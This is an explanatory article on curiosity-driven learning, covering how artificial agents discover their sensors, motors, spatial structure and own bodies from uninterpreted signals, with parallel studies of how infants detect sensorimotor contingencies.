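# Curiosity-driven learning of body, objects and environment by artificial agents

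## What the agent starts with and what it must discover

Curiosity-driven learning is a group of methods in robotics and machine learning that let an artificial agent gather its own experience and learn from it without a teacher or an assigned task. The agent sends commands to its motors, records how its sensor readings change, and uses these records to model its sensors and motors, its body, the objects around it and how they respond. "Curiosity" here means a number that the agent computes from its own models or experience and tries to maximize, which leads it to seek out situations from which it can still learn. The idea dates from around 1990 and has since drawn on reinforcement learning, theories of perception and infant psychology.

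A program might control a robot arm at the edge of a table, with a camera looking down on the scene and touch sensors on the gripper's fingers. On the table are a ball, a wooden box, a sheet of paper and a mug that someone has glued down, and a fan turns behind them. Many times a second the program receives a long list of numbers, and it can send back a short list that drives the motors. Neither list is labelled. At first the program cannot tell that entries 4,017 and 4,018 are neighbouring spots in the camera image, that entry 12,300 measures pressure on a fingertip, or that the long grey shape crossing the picture is the arm. *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) calls such signals "uninterpreted". It also reserves the word "robot" for the machine and "learning agent" for the program that observes and controls it. This distinction is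 useful because the learning agent at first knows nothing about the robot's body either.

Few experiments start with so little. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, put a simulated gripper with a camera and touch sensing in front of objects, much like the arm above, and gave it no task while it explored. But their program had separate networks for camera images and touch, and it received the touch readings as a grid, with the local pressure and shear force in each cell. The designers had therefore decided in advance which numbers came from sight, which came from touch, and which were adjacent. Judging a claim that a system "discovered" something requires knowing what its designers supplied.

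### Transitions and the models learned from them

Each step of the arm's experience is a *transition*, which consists of a sensory state s, a motor command m, and the next sensory state s′. The agent's whole experience is a stream of these triplets, (s₀, m₀, s₁), (s₁, m₁, s₂) and so on. The triplets include no labels for objects or for good outcomes.

A *forward model* is a learned function that predicts s′ from s and m. For the arm, it would predict what the camera and fingertips will register if the gripper closes now. An *inverse model* infers m from s and s′. For the arm, it would infer which command was sent from the scene before and after. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) cites a robot that learned by poking objects, with an inverse model trained to infer each poke from the change it caused.

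A *world model* is a forward model that can take its own output as its next input. The agent can use it to predict and compare the results of different sequences of commands before moving. Researchers use the term loosely, but *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines it more strictly than most. Under its definition, a system that generates plausible video qualifies only if it captures how the scene changes in response to the robot's actions.

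Raw sensor data make poor material for prediction, because most of the numbers in an image have no bearing on what happens next. Most recent systems therefore first pass the data through an encoder, a network that compresses them into a shorter code, the *latent representation*, and then predict codes instead of pixels. This introduces a difficulty that Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, set out clearly. If the encoder and the forward model train together with the sole aim of accurate prediction, the encoder can give every image the same code. Prediction is then perfect and worthless. Their remedy was to train an inverse model alongside, so that the three networks together minimise

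(error in predicting the next code) + λ × (error in recovering the command),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With identical codes the inverse model could do no better than guess the average command, so the encoder has to keep whatever in the two images reveals what the agent did.

The simplest test world used by Ivashkov and colleagues was a coloured dot on a white canvas of 64 by 64 pixels, and each command moved the dot. Each code could hold 64 numbers, but after training the codes varied along only two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. Ivashkov and colleagues then added a second dot that moved at random. The codes still varied along two directions. The encoder dropped the random dot because it didn't help to recover the command or predict the next code. The codes also varied along two directions when one command moved two dots together, and along four when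 each dot had its own command. An arm that learned in the same way would tend to ignore the fan.

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledged that such filtering has drawbacks. An encoder that receives one frame at a time cannot represent speed, and a later task may depend on something the agent could not influence during training. They also worked in simulation with prerecorded transitions, so their agent never chose its own actions.

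In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial to choose the commands that bring the most reward. After each transition it receives a reward, a number r. It adjusts its policy, the rule that picks m given s, to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The reward does not have to come from a task, so it can be based on curiosity instead.

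### What there is to find, and why looking is not enough

The agent must discover several kinds of structure in the arm's stream of transitions. One is the layout of the sensors, meaning which numbers belong to the same sense and which are neighbours within it. Another is space, in which quite different commands can bring the gripper to the same spot. The body is the part of the camera image that always follows the motor commands, and objects are patches of the scene that hold together when they move. The agent must also learn the dynamics, such as that the ball keeps rolling after a push and the box does not. These kinds of structure depend on one another. Kuipers and colleagues described a lattice of learning problems in which each result supplies the prerequisites for later ones, and found that even learning to follow a wall from raw signals took many separate learning algorithms.

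The agent may even have to discover that there is an outside world. In *Grounding Perception*, Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018) imagined an agent with one motor and one sensor that measures the distance to a wall. While the wall stays still, each motor position always gives the same reading, so the agent can explain everything it senses by its own movements alone. It has reason to assume that something else exists only when the wall moves and the same position gives a new reading.

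The glued mug shows why the arm would have difficulty learning all this by watching. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016), a survey of robots that act in order to perceive, describes a similar case, in which a robot must work out how many objects there are when two Lego blocks are firmly attached to a table. Looking more closely or from more viewpoints does not help much, but pushing does, because it produces a signal that would not otherwise exist. The survey describes a second benefit of acting. The same action in the same circumstances has repeatable effects, so a robot that takes its commands into account finds far more regularity in its sensor readings than one that ignores them. It can use this regularity to predict what it will sense, correct its beliefs about the scene when a prediction fails, and infer which action produced a given change.

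Evidence from people and animals points the same way, though not all of it isolates action. In an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson that the survey recounts, people had to find a matching object among irregular shapes. They were right 49% of the time from a single picture, 72% when they watched the shapes rotate, and 99% when they could handle them. Handling adds touch as well as control, so the last improvement cannot be attributed to action alone. Held and Hein's experiment with kittens isolates action better. In each pair, one kitten walked around a carousel, and its movements carried the other, in a basket, through the same visual scene. Only the kittens that had moved themselves developed normal visually guided behaviour.

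*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that artificial agents cannot learn a good representation, under one formal definition, from still images alone. Suppose an agent has a command that changes its own colour. In one world, repeating the command gives red, green, blue, red; in another, it gives red, blue, green, red. Shuffled photographs from the two worlds would look exactly the same, but an agent that saw its colour before and after a single command could tell which world it was in. The conclusion is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition already includes how commands transform the scene. The paper's experiments used a single disc on a small two-dimensional plane.

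The proof requires a record of commands and their effects, but the learner need not have chosen the commands. The dot world of Ivashkov and colleagues shows that someone else's record can be enough. The case for curiosity therefore rests on the fact that the choice of commands determines which transitions get recorded. Iten and colleagues observed that a robot acting at random spends most of its training waving in empty space. A gripper one centimetre above the ball is in almost the same position as one pressing on it, but the robot can learn about grasping only from the second.

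### Sensorimotor contingencies

The regularities that such an agent looks for are called *sensorimotor contingencies*, a term from a theory of human vision. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, defined them as the rules that govern how sensory input changes when the perceiver acts. They asked the reader to imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has scrambled its cables, so that the displays and controls no longer work as they did. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers could still work out which buttons move the vessel and which lights belong to its outer sensors. O'Regan and Noë held that the brain is in the same position, since nothing in a nerve signal marks it as sight or sound.

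On this account, the senses differ in the rules that govern how their signals change with movement. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, and goes blank when the eyelids close. Blinking doesn't affect sound, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears. The unlabelled arm could tell its senses apart in the same way, since closing the gripper on the box changes the fingertip readings abruptly but barely changes most of the picture.

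O'Regan and Noë separated contingencies that come from the sense organ, like those just described, from contingencies that come from the things sensed. Their example of the second kind is a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long line, each receptor that was on the line stays on it, and the stimulation does not change. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so an agent with unlabelled sensors can discover it. Laflaquière and colleagues built on this when they defined perception as sorting sensory inputs by the ways in which the agent can transform them. By this definition, a line is what stays the same under one movement, and a circle is what stays the same under another. *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures* (2018) is based on a related idea, that objects appear as stable structures in sensorimotor experience.

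Pak's (2025) review *Sensorimotor Contingencies* makes the concept more exact by separating constraints from habits. A constraint follows directly from physics. For example, the view slides right when the head moves left. A habit unfolds over time, as when a fielder runs so that the image of a ball keeps rising at a constant speed and growing at a constant rate until the ball lands in the hand. In the simplest mathematical version, the sensory state is a list of numbers, each action is a matrix, and multiplying the state by the matrix gives the next state. Pak points out that this version assumes that only the agent's own actions change what it senses. A moving fan would violate that assumption. Pak also notes that real sensors and muscles are not linear.

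Roboticists have adopted the concept of sensorimotor contingencies without all of the theory. O'Regan and Noë denied that seeing depends on an internal picture of the world, and offered their account as an explanation of conscious experience. Laflaquière and colleagues propose a different way for an agent to master contingencies, by storing them internally as predictive models. A robot that learns such models shows that the regularities can be learned from its data, but it does not help settle the dispute about consciousness or show that infants learn in the same way. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) does, however, describe the detection of contingencies as presumably a core mechanism by which infants come to tell their bodies from their surroundings.

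### Rewards that come from the learner itself

An *intrinsic reward* is a reward that the agent computes from its own models or experience instead of receiving it for a task. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan warned against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A robot that seeks to keep its battery charged has an internal motive, but its reward depends on a particular signal standing for energy. They count a reward as intrinsic only if it depends on the structure of the signals and would be the same whatever the signals stood for. By that standard, the curiosity reward used by Iten and colleagues is a mixed case. It comes from the agent's own uncertainty, but the designers gave uncertainty about touch extra weight because they knew what touch was useful for.

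Oudeyer and Kaplan divided intrinsic rewards mainly into two classes. *Knowledge-based* signals compare what the agent expected to sense with what it then sensed. The arm might earn reward for nudging the ball as long as it cannot yet predict where the ball will roll, or for getting better at predicting it. *Competence-based* signals concern control. The agent sets itself a goal, such as having the ball in the left corner, and its reward depends on how well its attempts succeed. An agent can have either ability without the other. The arm may learn to predict the fan's steady turning perfectly without being able to affect it, and an agent can learn to reach goals by trial and error without making explicit predictions. Oudeyer and Kaplan also described a smaller, "morphological" class, which rewards relations among signals at a single moment, such as many channels changing in step.

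Researchers draw the borders between the classes differently. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 rewards into three families: curiosity, which concerns prediction; entropy, which favours rarely visited situations even where the agent can already predict them; and competency. Oudeyer and Kaplan had classed rewards for rare events as knowledge-based, along with empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future sensory states. Keller and colleagues put empowerment under competency, which fits better because empowerment measures how many different outcomes the agent can bring about.

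Both halves of the subject, extracting structure and choosing experience, have roots in the early 1990s. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model. An earlier system, from 1990, was rewarded in proportion to its model's errors, and Schmidhuber saw that such an agent would keep seeking out whatever is inherently unpredictable. The 1991 system was instead rewarded for improving its model. In a simulated world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, its model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search. On extracting structure, David Pierce and Kuipers showed in 1997 how a simulated mobile robot could work out the arrangement of unknown sensors and the effects of unknown motors. Developmental robotics, whose robots acquire abilities step by step as children do, brought the two halves together.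 In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) observed that exploring seems to be its own reward for children and asked whether a machine could have a similar drive.

### How to tell whether an agent has discovered something

Researchers use four kinds of test: prediction, recognition, control and transfer to tasks. An agent can pass one and fail another.

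Prediction is the most direct test. The experimenter holds back some transitions, or runs the world model several steps ahead, and compares its predictions with what happened. In the dot world, Ivashkov and colleagues ran five commands in a row, and the predicted codes stayed close to the codes of the actual images. But a low error can mislead. An encoder that gives everything the same code makes no errors, and an arm that has only moved through empty air may predict the results of its usual movements well without having learned anything about contact.

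The test of recognition is whether the agent's internal states correspond to real things, so that the box counts as the same box when the arm meets it again. One common method is the probe, a small network trained afterwards to read a true quantity, such as the position of a cube, from the agent's frozen codes. Training a probe requires labels that the agent never had, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The test of control, in which the agent has to bring about a chosen state, shows whether the agent can use that information. In a simulated task with a robot gripper and a cube, Ivashkov and colleagues compared their method with one that uses a statistical rule to prevent identical codes. Probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the cube's position with their method and 99.3% with the other. When the agents had to plan how to reach a goal image, the success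 rate was 84% with their method and 59% with the other.

Transfer to tasks is the most demanding test, because experience gathered without a task must help with later tasks. *Zero-shot* performance is measured with no practice on the task, and *few-shot* performance after a little practice. In the experiments of Keller and colleagues, a zero-shot agent had never practised the task, but a separate module had learned from the task's reward signal during exploration and had trained a policy inside the world model. Few-shot agents took a further 200,000 practice steps with a simulated walker and 500,000 in a video game. The comparison of motives was fair because they prevented the 24 rewards from altering the world model directly, so each could influence it only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

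## Learning the layout of sensors, the effects of motors and the structure of space

An agent with unlabelled signals has to work out how its sensors are laid out and what its motors do before it can learn about objects. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, took a simulated robot from raw signals to following the walls of a room, and they reported where their method failed as well as where it worked.

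Their main test robot was a point moving about a simulated room of 6 by 4 metres. It had 29 sensors, each giving a number between 0 and 1. Twenty-four formed a ring, and each measured the distance to the nearest object in its direction, up to one metre, except for a broken one that always read 0.2. Another measured the battery's voltage. The last four made up a compass, in which the sensor for the direction closest to the robot's heading read 1. Two motor signals set the speeds of a right and a left tread, as on a tank. The learning agent's only prior information was that 29 numbers came in, two went out, and nothing would change while both motor signals were zero.

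### Grouping and arranging the sensors

The agent began by moving at random. It picked a command, held it for one second (ten time steps), and then picked another. After five minutes it had 3,000 sets of readings, and it compared every pair of sensors in two ways. One measure was the average difference between their readings at the same moment:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so d₁ is small for them. The other measure compared how often each sensor gave each value. The agent divided the range of readings into 50 intervals and recorded fᵢ(l), the share of the time that sensor i spent in interval l:

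d₂(i, j) = ½ × sum over all l of |fᵢ(l) − fⱼ(l)|

This measure is 0 when two sensors have the same distribution of readings and 1 when their distributions never overlap. It separates different kinds of sensor. For example, a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 has a different distribution from a light sensor that can take any value in between.

The agent counted two sensors as similar if they were close on both measures. Each sensor's limit for "close" was twice its distance from its best match, and a pair had to fall within both sensors' limits. By this rule the front sensor was similar to the two on either side of it. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring often face unrelated obstacles, so the agent also put two sensors in the same group if a chain of similar pairs connected them. All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group with nothing else in it. The broken sensor, the battery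 gauge and each of the four compass entries ended up alone, so the agent never found out that the compass entries belong together.

To recover the layout of the ring, the agent treated d₁ as a physical distance and looked for positions that would put every pair of sensors the right distance apart. An exact solution for 23 sensors can require 22 dimensions. The agent used metric scaling, a standard statistical technique, to rank these dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for, and kept only the two that came before the largest drop. It then adjusted the positions step by step to reduce the remaining mismatch, and the result was a ring with a gap where the broken sensor sat. The same procedure worked on a quite different simulated robot, a small camera that moved over a photograph. Its 25 light sensors came out as a roughly square grid.

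The recovered layout shows which sensors behave alike, and it matches the physical layout only in suitable surroundings. When Pierce and Kuipers put the first robot in a corridor six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides often gave similar readings, because both were close to a wall or both faced down the corridor. The best arrangement then needed four dimensions and no longer showed the ring of sensors.

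*Unsupervised Discovery of Behavioral Primitives from Sensorimotor Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (2025) applies the same idea to a body with several senses, a simulated torso with two flailing arms. The method identifies basic units of behaviour from how strongly the agent's joint, touch and visual signals vary together, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity.

### What the motors do

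Once the sensors have positions, the agent can detect movement across them. At each sensor it multiplies two quantities and reverses the sign:

v = −(change of the reading over time) × (change of the reading from one sensor to the next)

If readings rise in the clockwise direction and the reading at one sensor is falling, the whole pattern must be moving clockwise, so v is positive. The agent doesn't need to know that the pattern comes from a wall to infer this.

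Pierce and Kuipers had the agent try commands spread evenly over the possible combinations of the two motor signals, and found that 32 were enough. For 20 minutes the agent tried these in random order and in many places. It averaged the pattern of movement that followed each command, so that the peculiarities of each place tended to cancel out. It then used principal component analysis, which finds a few basic patterns whose weighted sums reproduce all the others. The strongest pattern was a pure turn and the next was forward motion.

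The patterns' strengths alone did not show how many kinds of motion the robot had. The first four patterns had strengths of 1.61, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.15, so the second, forward motion, was only slightly stronger than the third. The agent therefore kept a pattern only if a command it had tried produced something close to it, which left two. The matching commands were (−0.66, 0.74), which ran the treads in opposite directions, and (0.74, 0.68), which ran them together. The agent had found the robot's two degrees of freedom, its independent ways of moving, and then used "turn" and "advance" as its controls in place of the two treads. It arrived at the same controls on a simulated robot whose motor signals directly set turning and advancing.

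Errors in the previous step carry over to this one. In the narrow corridor, the agent correctly identified turning but concluded that there were three basic actions, two of which were poor versions of advancing.

### Finding and following paths

The agent still could not travel to a chosen place. To do so, it needed a quantity it could control. It generated candidates from the sensor readings, such as the smallest reading or a local minimum around the ring, and tested whether turning and advancing changed them predictably. Many failed, including the battery voltage, which hardly changed, and single distance readings, which changed unpredictably when the robot turned. Only the local minimum passed. An outside observer would recognise it as the distance to a nearby wall.

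Turning does not affect this distance. Advancing reduces it when the minimum lies ahead, increases it when the minimum lies behind, and leaves it the same when the wall is directly to one side. The agent learned these relationships separately for each position of the minimum around the ring. From them it derived a control law for homing, which drives forward or backward until the distance reaches a target of half the maximum, and a crude way of following a path, which is to advance when the wall is to one side. To correct drift, the agent made small turns while advancing and fitted a straight line to their effects. It found that turning changes how fast the distance grows or shrinks, and used a standard feedback formula to steer back towards the target.

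The agent could now describe the room as a finite set of views and actions, where a view is a place where one path ends or another becomes available. In a demonstration, a person chose among the available actions as the robot went round the room. The robot passed through 12 distinct views, and the agent recognised one of them when it returned to the same corner. Its knowledge of the sensors and motors also carried over to a T-shaped room, where it relearned only the control laws. It then used those control laws in an empty room without further learning.

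In a circular room three metres across, however, the agent found no controllable quantity. Next to a curved wall, even a few steps forward change the agent's distance from the wall, so the effect of advancing with the wall to one side was unpredictable.

Pierce and Kuipers stated that their method assumed a static world with no inertia, where nothing moved except the robot. It also required motor signals to have roughly linear effects almost everywhere and sensor readings to vary smoothly. Real sonar can violate the last condition because sound glances off smooth surfaces. The simulated sensors also had no noise. Pierce and Kuipers supplied the statistical methods, the rules for generating candidate quantities and templates for the control laws. They expected each new kind of robot to need one or more new rules at first, and described their result as an existence proof that showed one of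 the possible ways to solve the problem.

Kuipers and colleagues later replaced the hand-made rules with a general method that sorts sensor readings into typical patterns, and added reinforcement learning. In a simulated navigation task that took about 300 small movements, the agent learned to reach the goal with as few as nine larger actions that it had built itself. Place recognition reached 100% accuracy in two real environments, including the main corridor of an office building, but that experiment assumed the agent already had suitable control laws. Joseph Modayil and Kuipers then extended the approach to learning about objects.

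### Counting the dimensions of space

Pierce and Kuipers's agent learned a great deal about geometry, but its designers had given it methods for arranging things in space. A harder problem is for an agent to discover that space exists. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested how in the 1890s. If an object moves a metre away, an observer can restore the original view by moving a metre towards it. If the object changes colour, no movement will restore the view. Changes of position are therefore the changes that either the observer or the world can produce.

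Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a procedure that a simulated organism could carry out with unknown sensors and motors. It requires three counts:

- p, the number of independent ways in which the sensor readings change when the agent moves and the surroundings stay still;
- e, the same number when the surroundings change and the agent stays still;
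- b, the same number when both change.

A kind of change that both the agent and the surroundings can produce is counted in both p and e but only once in b, so p + e − b is the number of such kinds.

The simplest case is a strip of three light sensors that the agent can slide along a line in front of a scene. The scene can also slide along that line, and it can become brighter or darker. Suppose the sensors read 10, 20 and 40, and a small slide to the right changes them by +1, +3 and −2. A slide to the left reverses the signs, so the agent's movements produce only one independent pattern of change, and p = 1. If the agent stays still and the scene slides left, the readings again change by +1, +3 and −2. If the scene becomes 10% brighter, they change by +1, +2 and +4. Neither pattern is a multiple of the other, so e = 2. When the agent and the scene change together, every small change in the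 readings is a mixture of those same two patterns, so b = 2. The formula gives p + e − b = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is the correct dimension for a line.

If the scene could change brightness but never slide, e would be 1, b would still be 2, and the answer would be 0. The agent would have no evidence of space even though it was moving through it. The method therefore needs surroundings that move.

*Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, a follow-up by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, applied the count to the head of a virtual rat with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, facing nine light sources. They randomly mixed the 90 sensor signals into 300 inputs and drove the head through 300 similarly scrambled motor outputs. The scrambling doesn't matter in principle, because recoding the signals without losing information leaves all three counts the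 same.

The simulated head had 16 control parameters, but the algorithm found p = 14, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye had the same effect, changing how much light came in. It found e = 27, three directions of movement for each of nine lights, and b = 35. The formula therefore gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. This is the number of independent rigid movements, which can differ from the number of dimensions. Three-dimensional space has six such movements, three shifts and three turns, and a plane has three, two shifts and one turn. On a line, the two numbers are the same.

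The algorithm also found motor commands that produced the six movements. These commands moved the rat's head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination. Each command still mixed shifts with turns, and Philipona and colleagues were still working on separating them. The procedure depends on conditions that a real robot would find hard to meet. The surroundings must stay still while the agent moves, then move while the agent stays still, and the sensors must be rich enough to register every change in the surroundings. Philipona and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier version had needed unrealistically precise measurements.

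The count gives the number of movements but doesn't show where the sensors can go. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a related simulation of a robot arm with a light-sensitive retina at its tip. The arm had more joints than it needed, so many postures put the retina in the same place. The agent recovered the set of possible retina placements, which has the shape of a plane combined with a circle because each placement has two numbers for position and an angle for orientation.

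### Space as a by-product of prediction

Some methods are designed to find spatial structure. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) tested whether it would emerge in a network trained only to minimise the error in predicting its next sensor reading. Each motor command sets a posture, so the same command always puts the sensor in the same place relative to the agent's base. One part of the network turns a motor command into a code of three numbers. Another part predicts the next sensor reading from the current reading and the codes for the current and next commands.

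There is reason to expect spatial codes from this, because two postures that put a camera in the same place give the same image whatever the surroundings. If the network gives them the same code, it can apply what it learns from one to the other. To learn distances, the agent also needs its surroundings to move. Suppose the image changes from A to B as the agent moves from one posture to another. If the whole room then shifts and a different pair of postures gives A and then B, the camera must have travelled the same distance in the same direction both times. A network can make use of this by coding the two movements alike.

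Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz tested this in two simulations, with 50 runs per condition and 150,000 transitions per run. The first was a 10-by-10 grid that wrapped around at its edges. The agent had three motor values, one of which had no effect, and received four sensor readings from each square. The second was an arm with three segments and a camera in a room full of random objects, and the network received each camera image as an unstructured list of 768 numbers. In both, the agent chose its postures at random, and the conditions differed only in when the surroundings moved.

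| When the surroundings moved | Grid | Arm with camera |
|---|---|---|
| During every transition | Poor prediction and arbitrary codes | Codes roughly preserved which positions were close together |
| Never | Codes preserved which positions were close together, but distorted distances | The same, but less reliably |
| Between transitions | Codes preserved both closeness and distance | Codes preserved both closeness and distance |

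Two results for the arm differ from those for the grid, and the room caused both differences. Its walls limited how far the arm and the room could shift, so an arm stretched to the right never received the images from the far left. Each posture therefore had its own typical range of images, which gave the network some information about position even when single transitions were unpredictable. The room could also look much the same from two different places, and when it was static the network sometimes gave those places the same code. Moving the room between transitions prevented this.

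Shifting the room sideways between observations is equivalent to having a robot roll to a new spot, stop, and move its arm. The experiment was less general in other ways, since the camera never rotated, the surroundings shifted but never turned, and nothing in the room moved independently. The experimenters also controlled the timing of the shifts. The results were similar with codes of 25 numbers instead of three and with more complex bodies, but Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did not test whether the network could use its codes for planning, or how well it predicted situations outside its training data.

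### Recent tests

In 2025 and 2026 researchers have continued to look for spatial structure in networks trained to predict, though they usually supply the networks with more information at the start. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step. The network receives cues about its own movement and learns to predict its next sensory state. Its units developed hexagonal activity patterns like those of grid cells, neurons in mammals that fire at regularly spaced locations. But it was also trained on path integration, the task of tracking one's position from one's own movements, so its training required it to learn about space, which was not true of the networks of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz.

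Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, tested how the choice of experience affects the map that a predictive model learns. Their agents moved through a simulated maze that branched in two at every junction, with 127 positions and a reward at one dead end. They learned to predict their next position and the chance of a reward there. In exploratory mode, they favoured moves with high expected information gain, those expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty. In reward-driven mode, they headed for places where they predicted a reward. The agents shared the same network, training objective and maze, and differed only in how likely they were to switch to reward-driven mode at each exploratory step.

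The more the agents pursued reward, the worse they predicted the effects of their moves and the less orderly their latent representations were. In the exploratory agents, the codes along a path followed the order of depth in the maze, and moves into the maze formed separate clusters from moves out of it. Shilova and colleagues found this difference on all three of their measures, averaged over 30 runs. Purely exploratory agents were not the best at collecting rewards, because they had no preference for going back to the reward. The quickest agents had about a 2.5 to 5% chance per step of switching to pursuing reward. Agents that switched much more often did badly because they relied on incomplete maps and did not explore enough to correct them.

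This agent received its exact position as one of 127 labels and knew which moves were possible at each point, so it did not have to discover space as the virtual rat did. The experiment instead isolates how the agent's own choices affect how well the same learning method organises what it finds. Shilova and colleagues also trained the model on the recorded paths of thirsty mice in a real maze of the same shape. Paths from mice that had spread their visits more widely produced better-ordered codes, but nobody had controlled how much each mouse explored, so the comparison shows only an association.

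## Learning which part of the scene is one's own body

Most of the agents that learned about space did not have to recognise themselves, because their bodies did not appear in their sensory input. The table-top arm does appear in its camera image, as one of several unlabelled patches. The basic cue is that whatever moves in step with the agent's motor commands is probably the agent.

Suppose the shoulder motor runs during seconds 2, 3 and 5 of a six-second record. The patch that shows the arm moves during the same seconds. The fan turns throughout, so its motion carries no information about the motor, and the glued mug does not move. The ball moves during seconds 3 and 4, because the gripper hit it and it rolled on. Its motion depends on the agent's commands but does not match them. A box held in the gripper is the hardest case, because it moves exactly as the arm does until the gripper opens.

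*DIJE* (2025), a paper on how robots can find themselves in camera images, distinguishes methods that need a description of the robot from those that don't. With a description, engineers can generate simulated pictures of the robot and train a recogniser on them. The recogniser can also estimate the joint angles, but it cannot handle a tool attached later. Methods without a description detect motion in the image and measure how closely it follows the joints, using either correlation over time or mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another.

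### The same cue in infants

When a baby kicks, it can see its leg move and feel the movement through proprioception, the sense of position and movement from muscles and joints. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, tested whether babies connect the two. They seated 20 five-month-olds in front of two television screens for four minutes. One screen showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs. All the babies wore yellow booties, and each baby's live picture became the recording for the next baby, which balanced the amount of kicking on the two screens. The babies spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby's legs.

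They could have done this by comparing the screens with their own visible legs. When Bahrick and Watson hid the legs under a bib in a second experiment, the figure was 66%. In a third, they replaced the other baby with an earlier recording of the same baby in the same clothes, and the figure was 69%. Those babies could use little except the match between what they felt and what they saw. A group of 29 three-month-olds showed no overall preference, although 26 of them spent more than 60% of their looking time on one screen. Bahrick and Watson suspected that interest shifts from self to others at about this age, but acknowledged that a habit of looking to one side would produce the same pattern.

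Bahrick and Watson suggested that the live picture of their legs bored the older babies because it only repeated what they could already feel. A curious agent that seeks out what it cannot yet predict would behave the same way. They also drew on Watson's earlier proposal that a perfect match with one's own movements marks the self, while an imperfect match marks other people, as when a mother answers a smile in her own way. But a baby could notice the match without taking the legs to be its own, and Bahrick and Watson left open whether the babies recognized the legs as theirs.

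Rochat and Morgan (1995), in *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*, showed 60 infants two live videos of their own legs at once. Both videos matched the timing of the infants' movements and differed only in spatial arrangement. According to *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, infants notice when such a video shows the wrong leg moving, so they match more than timing. The preference for one video also varies between infants. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* cites evidence that infants whose mothers respond to them more promptly look longer at live than at delayed video of their legs. Infants also respond to things other than their bodies that move when they do. *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment* reports that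 infants looked more at an on-screen shape that moved with their heads, even when it lagged by 150 milliseconds.

Researchers have also studied whether infants know which limb produces an effect. In the mobile paradigm, an experimenter ties a ribbon from one of the baby's limbs to a mobile overhead, so that moving the limb moves the mobile. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which the ribbon was tied to one arm. Two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. Jacquey and colleagues interpret this as body knowledge narrowing from the whole body to single limbs, but note that it is hard to prove that detecting contingencies causes the change. Older babies may simply be better at holding the other limbs still.

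Researchers have also criticized most of this literature for treating babies' movements as a substitute for spoken answers and neglecting the experience of moving itself, as Sen and Gredebäck (2021) report in *Making the World Behave*. Laboratory effects have sometimes been weak. *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* describes an earlier experiment in which babies who controlled the display differed from the others only in how their activity changed over time. The new version gave a fixed response whenever an arm movement was large enough, and the groups differed clearly. Babies do not seem to need months of free movement to detect the link. The three-month-olds from Tajikistan in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* had spent most of their lives with their limbs bound in traditional cradles, but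 they still discovered that kicking moved the mobile, and kicked more with the connected leg.

Touch offers a second cue. When a baby touches its own cheek, it feels the contact in both the hand and the cheek, but when someone else touches its cheek, it feels the contact only in the cheek. In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded to the two kinds of touch. They watched for rooting, the reflex by which a baby turns its head and opens its mouth when something touches its face. The newborns rooted more to someone else's touch than to their own, which Rochat and Hespos took as a sign of an early sense of self.

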